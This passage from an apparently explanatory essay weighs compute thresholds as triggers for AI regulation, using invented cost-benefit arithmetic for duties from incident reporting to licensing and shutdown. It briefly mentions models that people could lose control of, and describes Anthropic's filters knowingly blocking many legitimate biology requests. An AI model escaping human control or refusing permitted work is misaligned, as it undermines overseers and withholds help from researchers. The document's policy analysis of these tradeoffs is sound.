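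Governments can pay for defenses or require them, but they can't observe resilience directly either. They would probably check whether a hospital installs updates within, say, 14 days and keeps backups, but a hospital that does both may still have a badly trained receptionist who gives away a password. Defenses can also do more against some threats than others. A software company can fix a flaw within days, while protecting a population against a new pathogen might take months.

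### When a poor proxy does little damage

Every alternative has errors of its own, so legislators have to ask how serious a trigger's errors are, which depends on the kind of rule it activates. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. If scientists don't understand a risk well, that can be a good reason to delay a ban, but it's also a reason to adopt process rules soon, because they produce the missing evidence.

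Casper and colleagues accept that compute and cost can be poor proxies for risk. But if developers only have to register models that cross a threshold with the government, they argue, registering a low-risk model creates some unnecessary paperwork, and the government learns who is building powerful models. They consider the downside "practically negligible" next to the dangers that AI might pose.

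Critics reply that small burdens add up. LawAI counts more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. If ten laws each required a report that cost $30,000 to prepare, a small company would pay $300,000. Casper and colleagues also propose 15 kinds of measure, some of which, such as risk assessments by outside experts, involve much more than paperwork. The researchers answer that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to take the most demanding measures. That's a good answer for those companies, but lowering a compute threshold mostly extends the rules to smaller ones.

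The critics also worry about false assurance. Six METR researchers now have employee-level access at Anthropic, and Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that so few people can examine only a small part of a frontier laboratory. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he calls the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance", though he would rather the researchers had access than not. Registration could mislead people more easily, because a customer might take an entry in a government database to mean that somebody had checked the model.

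Disclosure could also lead to stricter rules later, which some companies see as a reason to oppose it. Casper and colleagues think that would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and they see no case for protecting a democracy from information. This is their strongest reply because it applies even when the threshold is badly placed.

### What lowering a threshold might cost

An invented example shows how the same threshold can suit one duty and not another. Suppose that lowering a compute threshold brings in 38 more models, of which 3 are dangerous and 35 are harmless. Let *L* be the loss that society should expect from each dangerous model, meaning the probability of harm multiplied by its size. A duty prevents a share *e* of that loss and costs *c* for each model. Lowering the threshold then prevents 3*eL* of losses and wastes 35*c* on harmless models, so it pays when

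3*eL* > 35*c*

If the duty prevents a tenth of the loss (*e* = 0.1), *L* must exceed about 117 times *c*. For a duty that costs $1 million per model, the expected loss must exceed about $117 million, equivalent to roughly a 1.2 percent chance of $10 billion in damage. Including the cost for the three dangerous models would raise the multiple to about 127.

The next table keeps the same 38 models and changes the duty. All the figures are again invented.

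| Duty | Share of loss prevented | Cost per model | Lowering the threshold pays if *L* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 1 percent | $20,000 | $23 million |
| Safety framework and risk assessment | 10 percent | $2 million | $233 million |
| License before release | 40 percent | $50 million | $1.46 billion |

If the expected loss from each dangerous model is $100 million, the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP is worth using only to require incident reports. At $500 million, it is also worth using to require safety frameworks, but a licensing rule at that threshold would still waste far more than it saved. Legislators could therefore use 10^25 FLOP for reporting and 10^26 for licensing, even though the lower threshold is equally inaccurate for both.

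The result for reporting depends on someone acting on the reports. If officials rarely read them and the share of losses prevented falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, *L* must exceed $233 million, the same as for the much more expensive framework. The result would be worse if false assurance led companies and customers to relax their own checks enough to raise expected losses by 1 percent, because reporting would then prevent nothing overall and its entire cost would be wasted.

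Each further cut to the threshold is also likely to be harder to justify. If the next cut added 1 dangerous model and 100 harmless ones, a duty that prevented a tenth of the loss would be worth its cost only if *L* exceeded about 1,000 times *c*.

Amodei describes a real example of this choice. Anthropic wants its filters to catch nearly every attempt to make a biological weapon, so they also block many legitimate requests. Biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Anthropic accepts these mistaken blocks because it thinks a missed attempt could do enormous harm, but much of the burden falls on researchers who have done nothing wrong.

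Nobody knows *L* for real models, and people who think catastrophes are almost impossible will choose a much smaller value than people who expect one soon. The formula can't settle that disagreement. It also leaves out one benefit of cheap duties. Registration and incident reports could help people estimate *L* and *e* before they decide on a licensing rule.

California's proposed shutdown power would place a heavy burden on companies, but its trigger is closely tied to the harm it is meant to prevent. Officials could order a company to halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The company could challenge the order in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

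Suppose a shutdown costs $200 million and prevents 80 percent of *L*, the loss from a dangerous model, and that officials wrongly stop two harmless models for each dangerous one. The shutdown power is then worth its cost if *L* exceeds $500 million. Automatically shutting down all 38 models because of their training compute would be worthwhile only if *L* exceeded $2.9 billion. But officials might not get compelling evidence until most of the damage had been done. If a shutdown then prevented only 10 percent of the loss, *L* would have to exceed $4 billion to justify their power, and the automatic rule would do better because it acted sooner.
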